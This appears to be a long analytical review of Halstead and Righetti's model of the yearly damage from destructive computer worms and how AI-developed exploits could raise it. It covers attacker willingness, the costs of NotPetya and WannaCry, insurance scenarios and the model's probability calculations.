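Criminal groups risk more by releasing a worm. A worm could bring in more ransom than a targeted attack because it reaches more victims, but it also attracts more police attention. The gang would also have to negotiate with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones. The worm may also infect computers in the country that shelters the gang. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident.

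Conficker is the best example of this kind of restraint. Its Ukrainian creators had an exploit that met Halstead and Righetti's definition of elite. The worm infected about 10 million systems, so many that security researchers around the world began watching it. Its creators feared prosecution, so they never used it for a major attack.

States worry about diplomatic retaliation and about damage to themselves and their allies, and Johansmeyer writes that such fears have led to considerable restraint. A state that holds a rare exploit can also use it for espionage, which other governments tolerate in practice, unlike destructive attacks. A state that does want to destroy something often has more effective weapons than malware.

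North Korea has fewer of these worries. It is already under heavy sanctions, and few of its own computers are connected to the internet, although a worm could still hit China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade. It may avoid worms simply because theft pays better. The bitcoin addresses in WannaCry received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in the code, but even a well-made worm would be unlikely to earn as much as North Korea's largest thefts. Its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and, more recently, up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

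### The estimates

The table gives the probability that at least one attacker in each class would launch a data-damaging worm in a given year if able to. The survey figures come from the same respondents as the skill estimates.

| Attacker class | Authors: median | Authors: 90% interval | Experts: median | Superforecasters: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98–100% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 85% | 70–100% | 85% | 99% |
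| 3 | 4% | 2–5% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 4% | 2–5% | 57% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 1–5% | 35% | 5% |

All three groups think somebody in classes 1 and 2 would attack. The number of people in those classes is better evidence for this than the history of destructive worms. The medians don't show how much individuals disagreed. For every class, their answers ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%.

Halstead and Righetti base their figure for class 5 on one precedent in 26 years, NotPetya, which gives about 4% a year. As a check, they multiply a 0.4% to 4% yearly chance of war between two of the strongest states by a 20% to 50% chance that one of them would then use a destructive worm, which gives roughly 0.1% to 2% a year. But NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine, which is not one of the strongest states, so this calculation would leave out the only such attack that has happened. The true rate may still be lower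 than 4%, because Russia does not appear to have released another worm since, perhaps because NotPetya also hurt Russian companies.

For class 4, they reason that North Korea probably could have released a major worm between 1998 and 2009, since amateurs could, but did not. No attack in 12 years suggests a yearly chance of at most about 8%. This is weak evidence, because North Korea founded its main cyberattack unit only in 1998. The experts may have given more weight to the fact that North Korea later used an elite exploit in a worm within a month of getting it.

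### The dispute over class 3

The widest gap concerns class 3, the criminal gangs, industrial spies and terrorist groups, for which the three medians run from 4% to 90%.

The low figure is based mainly on history. Halstead and Righetti think that some criminal groups were very likely capable of creating a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, yet no group released one that it would have expected to harm a whole country or the world. Terrorists might not care about prison, but no terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm, and one that had would plausibly have claimed credit. Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether any terrorist group had the skill.

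They also estimate the yearly chance of a class 3 attack by scaling down from the amateurs in classes 1 and 2. Assuming class 3 has 10 to 100 times fewer members and the same mix of motives, they get about 2% to 17%. But their own survey found about a million hobbyists and at most 1,000 class 3 groups, a ratio of about 1,000 or more, which would put the chance below 1%. The assumption about motives is also doubtful, because criminal businesses are unlikely to have the same motives as teenagers who want to show off.

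The absence of attacks from 1998 to 2008 is evidence against the higher figures. If class 3 groups could have attacked throughout those 11 years, the probability of seeing no attack would have been about one in 24,000 at a yearly chance of 60%, 9% at 20%, and 64% at 4%. Of these rates, 4% fits the history best and 20% remains possible, but 60% looks far too high for the groups of that time.

Today's groups may be different because cryptocurrency has made ransoms much easier to collect, and many gangs now make their living by encrypting victims' files. A worm that spreads ransomware would count as data-damaging even if the gang wanted only money. Some criminals also seem to want reach more than secrecy. In May 2026, Google found an apparently AI-developed exploit that a criminal had planned to use against many targets.

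The respondents may also have had a less extreme attack in mind. Halstead and Righetti's reasons concern worms that could harm a small country or the whole world, while the survey asked about data-damaging worms in general. A gang unwilling to risk another NotPetya might still release a worm it expected to stay small.

Only one such gang would need to attack. If class 3 has 300 groups that decide independently, a 60% chance that at least one attacks in a given year implies that each group has about a one in 330 chance of attacking. A 4% chance implies about one in 7,300 for each group, which is very low for a class that includes terrorists.

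Halstead and Righetti's 90% interval for class 3, 2% to 5%, is hard to defend. They say they have low confidence in the estimate, and the interval excludes most of the 2% to 17% range from their own calculation. When the evidence about attackers' skills was ambiguous, they moved their estimates towards the respondents', but not here. An interval from about 2% to 50% would reflect the evidence better.

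### What the missing attacks mean

Halstead and Righetti give two explanations for the lack of recent worms. They think amateurs stopped because they could no longer make them, and that gangs and states have mostly chosen to hold back. The explanations are largely compatible because these groups behaved differently. Amateurs released worms repeatedly while it was easy and stopped when software companies made it harder, whereas Conficker's creators had a powerful worm already running and decided not to use it.

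The 2017 leak was a partial test of who would attack if they could, because it gave everyone an elite exploit, yet no amateur or gang did serious damage with a worm. Halstead and Righetti think the amateurs lacked the skill and say the gangs may have been unwilling. EternalRocks, a harmless worm built from the same leak, suggests that some amateurs may also have been unwilling. Nobody knows who made it or how skilled they were, but they were most of the way to a destructive worm and chose not to finish it.

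The behavior of hackers in 2000 may also be a poor guide to that of hackers in 2026. People who want to prove their skill now have safer ways to do it, such as entering hacking competitions or reporting flaws to companies for a reward. Anyone who can make an elite exploit can sell it for millions of dollars, which is a strong reason not to waste it on a worm. These alternatives probably make skilled hackers less willing to attack than their predecessors were.

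AI could weaken that restraint. If thousands of people could make elite exploits, the price would collapse, and a hacker would give up much less by using one in a worm instead of selling it. A state that now saves its exploits for spying would also give up less by using one in an attack. Halstead and Righetti's formula omits this effect because it holds attackers' willingness constant when AI improves their ability.

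## What one large attack costs

The third factor in the worm model, after skill and willingness, is the damage a single attack would do. Halstead and Righetti estimated this themselves rather than asking their survey respondents, because they think the answer depends more on economics than on knowledge of hacking. Most of their evidence comes from NotPetya and WannaCry, and even for these two worms their low and high estimates differ by a factor of three or four.

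### Direct and indirect costs

Direct costs fall on the organisations whose computers a worm infects. They lose sales while their systems are down, pay people to clean or replace machines, and sometimes owe compensation. Indirect costs fall on suppliers, customers and consumers whose computers still work. NotPetya cost the Danish shipping company Maersk about $300 million, and its staff had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to Columbia SIPA (2022), so the outage affected trade well beyond the company.

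A company's lost revenue can overstate the loss to society. If an exporter moves a $1 million contract from Maersk to a competitor, the competitor gains about as much revenue as Maersk loses. Society loses only from the delay and the trouble of switching. Other sales are only delayed. The skincare company Beiersdorf reported that NotPetya had pushed €35 million of sales from one quarter into the next. Lost revenue also overstates the victim's own loss, because the victim spends less on things like fuel when its ships stay in port.

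Clean-up costs are clearly a loss to society, because the technicians and new computers could have been used for something else. The food company Mondelez put its NotPetya losses at $180 million, including $84 million for investigating the attack and restoring its networks. At Nuance, which provides transcription software to hospitals, restoration accounted for $24 million of the $92 million total. The clear loss to society can therefore be as little as about a quarter of a victim's reported cost.

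### Why the older figures are unreliable

Published damage figures for worms released before 2009 are too unreliable to use. At one congressional hearing in November 2003, speakers and sources put the damage from the SoBig worm at between $500 million and $30 billion. One source for Johansmeyer's list of major attacks says that the Melissa worm cost more than $1 billion, but gives no calculation. In his plea agreement, Melissa's creator admitted to causing a little over $80 million in damage.

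Where sources disagree, Johansmeyer uses the higher figure. He wants to show that cyber catastrophes cost less than many people claim, and his argument is stronger if it holds even with the higher figures. In a damage model, the same choice leads to overestimated losses. To estimate how large the error might be, Halstead and Righetti started from the list's total for 1999 and assumed that losses then grew at the rate in a survey of American organisations. This gave about $4 billion for 2003, compared with $120 billion in the published figures. They would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

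The best-known figures for the 2017 worms are also poorly documented. The usual $10 billion estimate for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, and nobody has published the calculation. Two common figures for WannaCry, $4 billion and $8 billion, trace to the cyber insurance company Cyence, but Halstead and Righetti could not find Cyence's original estimate.

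### Measuring NotPetya through supply chains

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains its method. For *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for victims. They identified eight listed companies with usable data and added up their reported losses, which came to $1.8 billion. The largest loss was $670 million at the drug company Merck, which could not fill orders for some of its vaccines, and the smallest was $15 million at the advertising company WPP.

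Indirect losses are harder to measure because a company's profits change for many reasons. Crosignani and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. They used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight victims. They compared these firms with others of similar size in the same country and industry that had no link to the victims.

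They illustrate the design with two American makers of medical equipment. One ships its products with Maersk, and the other uses Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not hit. Suppose the first firm's yearly profit falls from 6% of its assets to 4%, while the second's falls from 6% to 5.5%. The drops are 2 and 0.5 percentage points, so the attack's estimated effect is a drop of 1.5 points.

The method works only if the two groups' profits would have followed similar trends without the attack. That is plausible here because their profits did so before 2017, and because NotPetya reached its victims through Ukrainian accounting software, so which firms it hit had little to do with how well those firms' customers in other countries were doing.

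The customers' profits, measured as a share of assets, fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points relative to similar firms, about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. The drop was 2.9 points for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers of their customers.

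The damage can spread through payment terms as well as interrupted deliveries. Gofman (2020), in a conference discussion also titled *Pirates without Borders*, pointed out that a victim short of cash may ask its suppliers for more time to pay and give its customers less. The damage may also spread through connections between trading partners' computer systems.

Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. The published version, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), also reports a fourfold amplification. The $7.3 billion is lost profit, not lost revenue as Halstead and Righetti's main text describes it.

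### How far to trust the $7.3 billion

Crosignani and colleagues seem to have calculated the $7.3 billion total by taking 1.3% of the affected customers' profits, which does not follow directly from the 1.3-point result. In the working paper's summary statistics, those customers have combined profits of about $560 billion a year and combined assets of about $9 trillion. A loss of 1.3% of assets would be nearly $120 billion a year. Crosignani and colleagues call their total conservative.

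The $120 billion figure is surely too high. The analysis weights every customer equally, but the largest quarter of them own about four-fifths of the assets, and companies that large rarely depend on one supplier. The average effect is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. The study is good evidence that NotPetya hurt its victims' customers, but much weaker evidence of how much they lost.

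Some of the study's other biases make the cost look too high. The losses of Maersk's customers may be gains for their competitors, and those competitors are in the comparison group. If a firm that used Maersk loses $1 million in profit to a firm that used Evergreen, the gap between them widens by $2 million, although society has lost almost nothing. The direct losses are also overstated because they include sales that went to rivals or were only delayed.

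Other biases make the estimate too low. The study leaves out governments, hospitals and all companies in Ukraine and Russia, although Ukraine had about 75% of the infections. Some private companies may also have been hit without reporting it. If their customers ended up in the comparison group, that group would look worse off than it should, and the estimated effect would be too small.

The direct and downstream losses add up to $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. This leaves out infections in Ukraine, which Halstead and Righetti calculate would raise the total to about $17 billion, after allowing for lower incomes there. They can't tell how much to subtract for rivals' gains, so they settle on roughly $10 billion.

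Dollar totals also don't show who suffered most. Income per person in Ukraine was 10 to 20 times lower than in other affected countries, so Ukrainian losses look small in dollars. But losing $100 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and much of the harm to people's lives was probably in Ukraine.

### A lower estimate from Ukraine

Halstead and Righetti's second method for NotPetya starts with a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million. Dividing this by an estimated 500,000 Ukrainian infections gives about $1,100 each. They then assume that the cost of an infection rises in proportion to a country's GDP per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, for example, so they count each German infection as 17 times as costly. Their total for all affected countries is $2.6 billion.

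The evidence for both starting figures is weak. The article that quoted the minister also quoted the head of Ukraine's cyber police, who called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations". The infection count comes from one anonymous expert at a security company, who based it on what he saw while helping large organisations recover.

The $2.6 billion result also looks too low compared with the victims' own reports. The eight companies' losses come to about $2.2 billion after adjusting for inflation. Adding the minister's $560 million for Ukraine brings the total above $2.6 billion, before counting any other victim or any customer. Some of the reported losses were other companies' gains, so $2.6 billion is not impossible as a loss to society, but Halstead and Righetti are right to give more weight to the higher figure.

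### What WannaCry cost

No one seems to have measured WannaCry's total cost rigorously, so Halstead and Righetti estimate it in two ways. They first assume that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which they put at about $17,000. With about 230,000 infected systems, the total is about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. It encrypted files but left the operating system working, and in some cases victims could recover the files without paying.

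This upper bound for WannaCry is only as reliable as the NotPetya estimate it is based on. If NotPetya cost $10 billion and infected 664,000 systems, each infection cost about $15,000, and the upper bound falls to $3.5 billion. If NotPetya cost $17 billion, the upper bound rises to about $6 billion.

The other method starts with the worm's cost to England's National Health Service, one of its best-known victims. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues put the cost to hospitals and specialist clinics at £5.9 million, while the health department's estimate was £92 million. Halstead and Righetti scale up the hospital figure to the whole health service and then to the world, and get about $1 billion, though they have little confidence in those steps.

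The estimate depends heavily on those steps. According to a footnote in their report, if the world economy had lost the same share of its income as the health service lost of its budget, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. That is probably much too high, because few organisations suffered as badly as the health service. Still, Halstead and Righetti chose their range of $1 billion to $4 billion by judging which method to believe, and the true figure could lie outside it.

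Halstead and Righetti base their view that no cyberattacks have cost more than NotPetya and WannaCry on these figures. They cite a US government review in which the costliest other incident was the $760 million hack of the federal personnel office. NotPetya appears to be the costliest attack, but WannaCry's rank is less certain because Equifax reported that its data breach had cost it about $1.4 billion, more than the lower estimate for WannaCry.

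### WannaCry without the kill switch

Both worms could have done much more damage. Microsoft had already patched the flaw they used, and Russia had aimed NotPetya at one country. WannaCry also contained a kill switch. Each copy checked whether a certain web address was live and, if it was, did not encrypt the computer. About seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address for a small fee, and the damage slowed sharply. The security company Kryptos Logic later claimed that registering the address had prevented 14 million to 16 million infections and reinfections.

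To estimate what WannaCry would have cost without its kill switch, Halstead and Righetti assume that infections would have kept doubling every 1.2 hours. After *t* more hours, the number of infected systems would be about 230,000 × 2^(*t*/1.2). They also assume that none of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers had the patch, and that each infection would have cost about $8,700, as in the real attack.

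| Extra hours | Infections with constant doubling | Damage with constant doubling | Infections if growth slows as targets run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion | 736,000 |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion | 7 million |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion | 65 million |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion | 153 million |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion | 211 million |

Halstead and Righetti do not believe the larger totals, partly because a worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of computers to infect. In the simplest epidemic model, the number of new infections per hour is *r* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*), where *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the number that were vulnerable at the start, and *r* is the early growth rate. When almost every target is still uninfected, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When half the machines are infected, half of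 the worm's attempts reach a machine that already has it. The number of infected machines therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the same starting figures. It rules out the bottom row, where constant doubling would infect more computers than were vulnerable. But it barely changes the $674 billion estimate, because after ten hours the worm would still have reached less than a fifth of its targets. Anyone who rejects that estimate has to doubt the growth rate, the assumption that nobody responds, or the cost per infection.

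The growth rate is open to doubt. At one doubling every 1.2 hours, a worm grows only 57-fold in seven hours. To reach 230,000 machines in that time, WannaCry would have had to start on about 4,000. If it started on fewer, it must have spread faster at first and then slowed before the researcher found the kill switch.

As evidence that the early spread was exponential, Halstead and Righetti cite *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022), which analyses 15 recordings of WannaCry spreading among virtual machines. Infected machines often stopped attacking for a while before starting again, so Chernikova and colleagues added a dormant state to the usual model, as well as a state for recovered machines. The resulting model fitted the recordings better than simpler ones did. But they studied spread only within a single local network,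 because they could not observe how the worm moved between networks, so their results provide little evidence of how fast it would have crossed the internet in its eighth or seventeenth hour.

The longer the attack lasted, the more owners would also have disconnected their machines or installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti think this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. Attackers could leave owners less time to respond by making the worm spread quietly before doing any harm, but such a worm would be harder to write.

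Finally, costs rise more slowly than the number of infections. A company may have to stop work when a tenth of its computers fail, so losing the rest adds much less to the cost. Cleaning 100 million machines also costs less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million, because technicians can reuse the same methods. For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti also doubt that total costs would exceed $100 billion, though they describe this as a subjective guess.

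They do not discuss an effect that could raise the cost per infection. Customers with several suppliers got through NotPetya without measurable losses, presumably because they could buy elsewhere. A worm that stopped most shipping companies at once would leave customers without alternatives. A very large attack might also cause shortages of technicians and replacement computers.

Two further extrapolations from NotPetya give very different estimates of what a global attack would cost. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, and the same share of world GDP would be $408 billion. A different Ukrainian official said that it destroyed 5% of the country's computers. Destroying 5% of the world's two billion computers, at $500 each, would cost $50 billion, but this counts only the hardware, not lost business. Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion for this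 second estimate, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

### The Lloyd's scenarios

Insurers have estimated the cost of a large attack by imagining one and adding up the losses. *Bashe attack* (2019) comes from CyRiM, a research project led by a Singapore university, with the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies among its partners. In the scenario, a criminal group emails companies a fake notice about a year-end bonus. When one employee opens the attachment, ransomware encrypts computers across the company's network and forwards the email to everyone in the victims' address books. The ransomware reaches nearly 30 million devices within 24 hours.

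The scenario comes in three versions. The most severe, X1, also wipes backups.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices that the malware can attack | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Share of companies infected, depending on size and sector | 1–9% | 2–16% | 3–21% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
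| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |
| Loss per infected computer | $2,800 | $2,600 | $2,600 |

To build these totals, the researchers gave each industry a vulnerability score from 1 to 5, based on its past malware infections and current defences. Retail and banking scored 5, while mining scored 1. A company's chance of infection depends on its industry's score and its own size. In S1, for example, the worm infects 8% of the largest retailers but only 1% of medium-sized mining companies. The score also determines how far the worm spreads inside each company. In a typical infected company, it reaches about 15% of the computers.

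The researchers then estimated the costs, putting the cleaning of a device at $350 and the ransom at $700, though few victims pay it. Most of the direct loss is lost business, which makes up $50 billion of the $59 billion in S1. That figure depends on how long companies are out of action, and Halstead and Righetti could not work out where the estimates of that time come from. For the indirect loss, the researchers used data on trade between industries to work out how much a stoppage in one would cost the others.

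In all three versions, each dollar of direct loss causes about 45 cents of indirect loss. Crosignani and colleagues found that each dollar of direct loss from NotPetya caused about four dollars of indirect loss. Applying their ratio to S1 would raise its total from $85 billion to nearly $300 billion. However, NotPetya's eight known corporate victims included Maersk and FedEx, which serve many other businesses, whereas the imaginary worm hits companies of every kind. When 250,000 companies are down at once, many of the customers who would suffer indirectly are already direct victims. A ratio well below four is therefore reasonable, but nobody has tested whether 0.45 is right.

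Halstead and Righetti note that the loss per infected computer in the scenarios is far below their $17,000 for NotPetya, which suggests that their own extrapolations are too high. They also note that the scenarios involve tens of millions of infections rather than hundreds of millions.

Both lessons may understate what a worm with an elite exploit could do, since it would not need anyone to open an email. The scenario also limits a worm to little more than 40% of a company's computers, but NotPetya infected 90% of those at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry infected the same share at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. The totals also leave out public bodies, such as the English health service. On the other hand, even the mildest version of the scenario attacks 43% of the world's devices, about twice the share that was vulnerable to WannaCry.

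CyRiM describes the scenarios as a stress test rather than a forecast, and says even X1 is not an upper bound on losses. It estimates that insurance would cover only 9% to 14% of the damage, so the total of insurance claims after a real attack would be only a small part of its cost.

### The range for an attack today

Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case version of either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. Similar damage would be harder to cause now. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected. Modern security software also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine suddenly scanning a whole network, so it may catch a worm that uses an unknown flaw. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this detection would work, because the best attack methods are secret.

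They therefore treat the old worst cases as close to the limit of what is feasible today, and use about $150 billion, roughly the total for S2, as the upper end of their range. This figure is a judgement and could be too high or too low. It is higher than their own figure of $100 billion for 2017, even though they think defences have improved. But it comes from a scenario that its makers did not intend as a limit, and it is in 2019 prices. Inflation alone would put S2 close to $200 billion today.

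AI could also change which outcomes are likely. It could help attackers avoid mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch, or find flaws that have no patch yet. It could also give worms to people who want to do as much damage as possible, whereas Russia mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine with NotPetya.

The lower end of the range is less settled, and Halstead and Righetti use different figures in different places:

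- Their chapter on damage gives $10 billion to $150 billion.
- Their risk model uses $1 billion to $150 billion for the survey respondents' estimates.
- To convert the respondents' direct forecasts into dollars, they use $10 billion to $100 billion.

The last range reasonably starts at $10 billion, because that forecast covered only attacks costing at least that much. But $10 billion is too high as a general minimum, since it implies that any successful worm would cost at least as much as NotPetya, and it excludes the real WannaCry attack. Even $1 billion may be too high for the risk model, because survey respondents estimated how likely attackers were to launch a data-damaging worm of any size. Some of those worms would fail to spread far, especially if amateurs wrote them.

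The choice of range matters because the model multiplies the chance of an attack by its cost. On a logarithmic scale, which suits such wide ranges, the midpoint is about $39 billion for the first range, $12 billion for the second and $32 billion for the third. Lowering the minimum from $10 billion to $1 billion cuts the cost of a typical attack by more than two-thirds, without any new evidence about worms.

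## How the factors combine into expected damage

Halstead and Righetti's model multiplies three factors: the chance that attackers can build a data-damaging worm, the chance that they would release it, and the cost of one attack. The result depends heavily on what each factor describes, and a single assumption about which tasks AI helps with can change it more than tenfold.

### The formulas

The model starts with each attacker class separately. The chance that class *i* launches a worm in a given year is

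*p*ᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is itself the product of the chance of developing an elite exploit and the chance of completing the other tasks once an exploit is available.

Adding up the five results would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it. The model therefore works out the chance that nobody attacks. A class with a 3% chance of attacking has a 97% chance of staying quiet, and multiplying the five chances of staying quiet gives the chance of a year without a worm. Subtracting that from 1 leaves the chance of at least one attack:

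P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together for all the classes". The expected damage is then

expected damage = P(at least one attack) × cost of an attack

Halstead and Righetti do this calculation twice. The first run gives the baseline damage, which assumes that AI improves no further. The second assumes Elite Exploit Uplift, their hypothetical finding that AI lets a quarter of class 2 attackers develop elite exploits. The difference between the two is the marginal damage:

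marginal damage = expected damage with the new capability − baseline damage

If the model did not subtract the baseline risk, it would attribute to AI the damage from worms that Russia or China could release anyway. The baseline is already out of date because the survey behind it ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Some of the risk the model counts as marginal may now be part of the existing risk.

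The formula also uses the same cost in both runs and for every class, and it assumes defenders gain nothing from AI. If amateurs' worms caused half as much damage as states' worms, the damage AI adds through amateurs would halve. The baseline would hardly change, because amateurs contribute almost nothing to it.

### Why only the first attack counts

The model covers only the first large attack of the year. Halstead and Righetti leave out later attacks because they can't tell whether the first would make them more or less likely. A major worm might frighten companies into improving their security, as the worms of the early 2000s did, or it might inspire imitators. Halstead and Righetti also argue that AI companies' safety policies are meant to prevent sudden catastrophes through action taken before a model's release, so it helps to know how much damage could occur before society responds.

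In 2017, counting only the first attack would have missed about ten-elevenths of the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya. NotPetya came six and a half weeks after WannaCry and cost about ten times as much.

Attacks are especially likely to cluster when many people gain the same ability at once, as happened when the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploits. An AI model that anyone could download would have a similar effect. The marginal damage from the first attack therefore probably understates the marginal damage over a year, unless defenders react very quickly.

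### An illustration from the medians

The following table puts Halstead and Righetti's median estimates into the formula. It is only an illustration, because multiplying medians ignores the uncertainty around each one.

| Attacker class | Develops elite exploit | Manages other tasks | At least one willing | Chance of attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
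| 3 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4.2% chance of an attack each year, or about one every 24 years. States account for nearly all of this risk. Hobbyists and professional hackers almost certainly include someone willing to attack, but they are so unlikely to be capable of it that they barely affect the total.

The formula treats the classes as independent, although in 2017 one leak gave attack tools to both North Korea and Russia. This matters little for the baseline. The chance of at least one attack would be 2.9% (the figure for class 5 alone) if the classes always attacked in the same years, and 4.3% (the sum of the column) if they never did.

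Suppose that AI raises class 2's chance of developing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else. The chance that class 2 attacks becomes 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7%, and the overall chance rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. Most of the hackers who developed an exploit would not know how to turn it into a working worm.

If AI also makes the other tasks certain to succeed, class 2's chance becomes 0.25 × 1 × 0.85 = 21%, and the overall chance rises to about 25%. This is 20 percentage points above the baseline, more than twelve times the 1.6-point increase in the first case.

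Both cases are consistent with Elite Exploit Uplift, which doesn't cover the other tasks. If AI that can write exploits can also write worms, as Halstead and Righetti think likely, the second case is closer to the truth. But a company that tested its model only on exploits would not know which case applied. The tests would be much more informative if they also covered the remaining steps.

### How a skewed range raises the average

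Estimating expected damage from these probabilities requires the average cost of an attack, which can be much higher than the median cost. Suppose that Halstead and Righetti's range of $1 billion to $150 billion is a 90% interval and that costs follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude. The logarithm of the cost then follows a bell curve, so a cost at least three times the median is as likely as one at most a third of it.

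If the cost of a worm follows a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of $1 billion to $150 billion, the median is the square root of 1 × 150, or about $12 billion. The mean is higher by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the cost. Since σ = ln(150) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.52, the factor is about 3.2 and the mean is about $39 billion. Half of all worms would cost less than $12 billion, but a few extremely costly ones raise the mean.

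About 45% of the mean comes from the 5% of attacks that would cost more than $150 billion, which is Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound for a plausible loss. Capping every attack at $150 billion would cut the mean to about $29 billion, so a quarter of the expected damage in this illustration comes from the part of losses above that bound.

The lower end of the range affects the mean much less than the median. Raising the minimum to $10 billion more than triples the median but raises the mean only from $39 billion to $54 billion, because small attacks contribute little to the mean in either case.

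With a mean of $39 billion, the illustration gives these results:

| Scenario | Chance of attack in a year | Expected damage | Marginal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.2% | $1.6 billion | – |
| 25% of class 2 can develop exploits | 5.8% | $2.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| The same, and all of classes 3 and 4 can too | 9.5% | $3.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 25% of class 2 can develop exploits, and the other tasks are certain to succeed | 25% | $9.6 billion | $8.0 billion |

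The third scenario is included because an AI model that helped individual hackers would presumably help criminal gangs and smaller states too. Halstead and Righetti therefore re-estimate the capability of every class under Elite Exploit Uplift. But they estimate that these groups are rarely willing to attack, which limits how much AI can add to expected damage. Even if classes 3, 4 and 5 were all certain to be able to build worms, the chance that at least one of them attacked would be only 11% a year.

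### The Monte Carlo simulation

A single calculation cannot show how uncertain the answer is. Halstead and Righetti estimate that class 4 attackers have a 33% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, with a range of 5% to 60%. They put class 2 attackers' chance of managing the other tasks between 1% and 20%.

A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by repeating the calculation many times with different inputs. The program fits a curve to the low, middle and high values for each input and draws a random number from each curve. One draw might combine a 12% exploit chance for class 4 with an $80 billion attack, and the next might combine 45% with $3 billion. After thousands of draws, the program sorts the results. The middle result is the median, and removing the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% interval.

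The shape of the probability curves made little difference, typically changing the median expected damage by less than 20%. Halstead and Righetti tried lognormal curves, which can produce impossible values above 100% that the program has to cut back, and beta curves, which stay between 0% and 100% but are harder to fit.

The simulation's central estimates of marginal damage are roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but the uncertainty around them is much larger. For each group of estimators (the authors, the experts and the superforecasters), the top of the 90% interval for expected damage is 10 to 100 times the bottom. The three groups' medians are usually within a factor of ten of one another.

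That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Halstead and Righetti supplied the cost of an attack, so the experts and superforecasters could disagree only about its probability, which cannot exceed 100%. Any error in the cost range would affect both groups' estimates of expected damage.

The central estimates are medians, so they can be well below the average damage. If each draw includes one cost from the skewed range, the median result will be close to the chance of an attack times the median cost of $12 billion, whereas the average uses the mean cost of $39 billion. In the last scenario of the illustration, marginal damage is $2.5 billion using the median and $8 billion using the mean. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, since rare disasters are part of what the money is meant to prevent.

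The intervals may also be too narrow. Halstead and Righetti warn that the factors in a model are often correlated, which amplifies its errors. If exploits are easier to develop than people think, for instance, they are probably easier for both gangs and states. A simulation that draws every input separately will rarely combine several high values, so it will understate the chance of a very high total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes SaferAI's cyber models, which use a Bayesian network, where the probability of one factor can depend on the values of others.

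A simulation cannot correct a formula that leaves something out, which is one reason Halstead and Righetti also asked their respondents to estimate the total risk directly.

### Where each group thinks the risk comes from

The three groups disagree substantially about which attackers cause the expected damage, especially after Elite Exploit Uplift. The next table shows why by applying the formula to each group's median inputs for the baseline. The simulation uses the full ranges, so its shares can differ from those in the table.

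| | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack in a year | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |
| Share from classes 1 and 2 | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |
| Share from class 3 | 2% | under 1% | 40% |
| Share from class 4 | 31% | 21% | 43% |
| Share from class 5 | 67% | 79% | 17% |

The experts attribute most of the risk to the strongest states, which they consider far more willing to attack than the other two groups do. The superforecasters worry more about smaller states and about criminal gangs, whose willingness they rate highest of the three groups.

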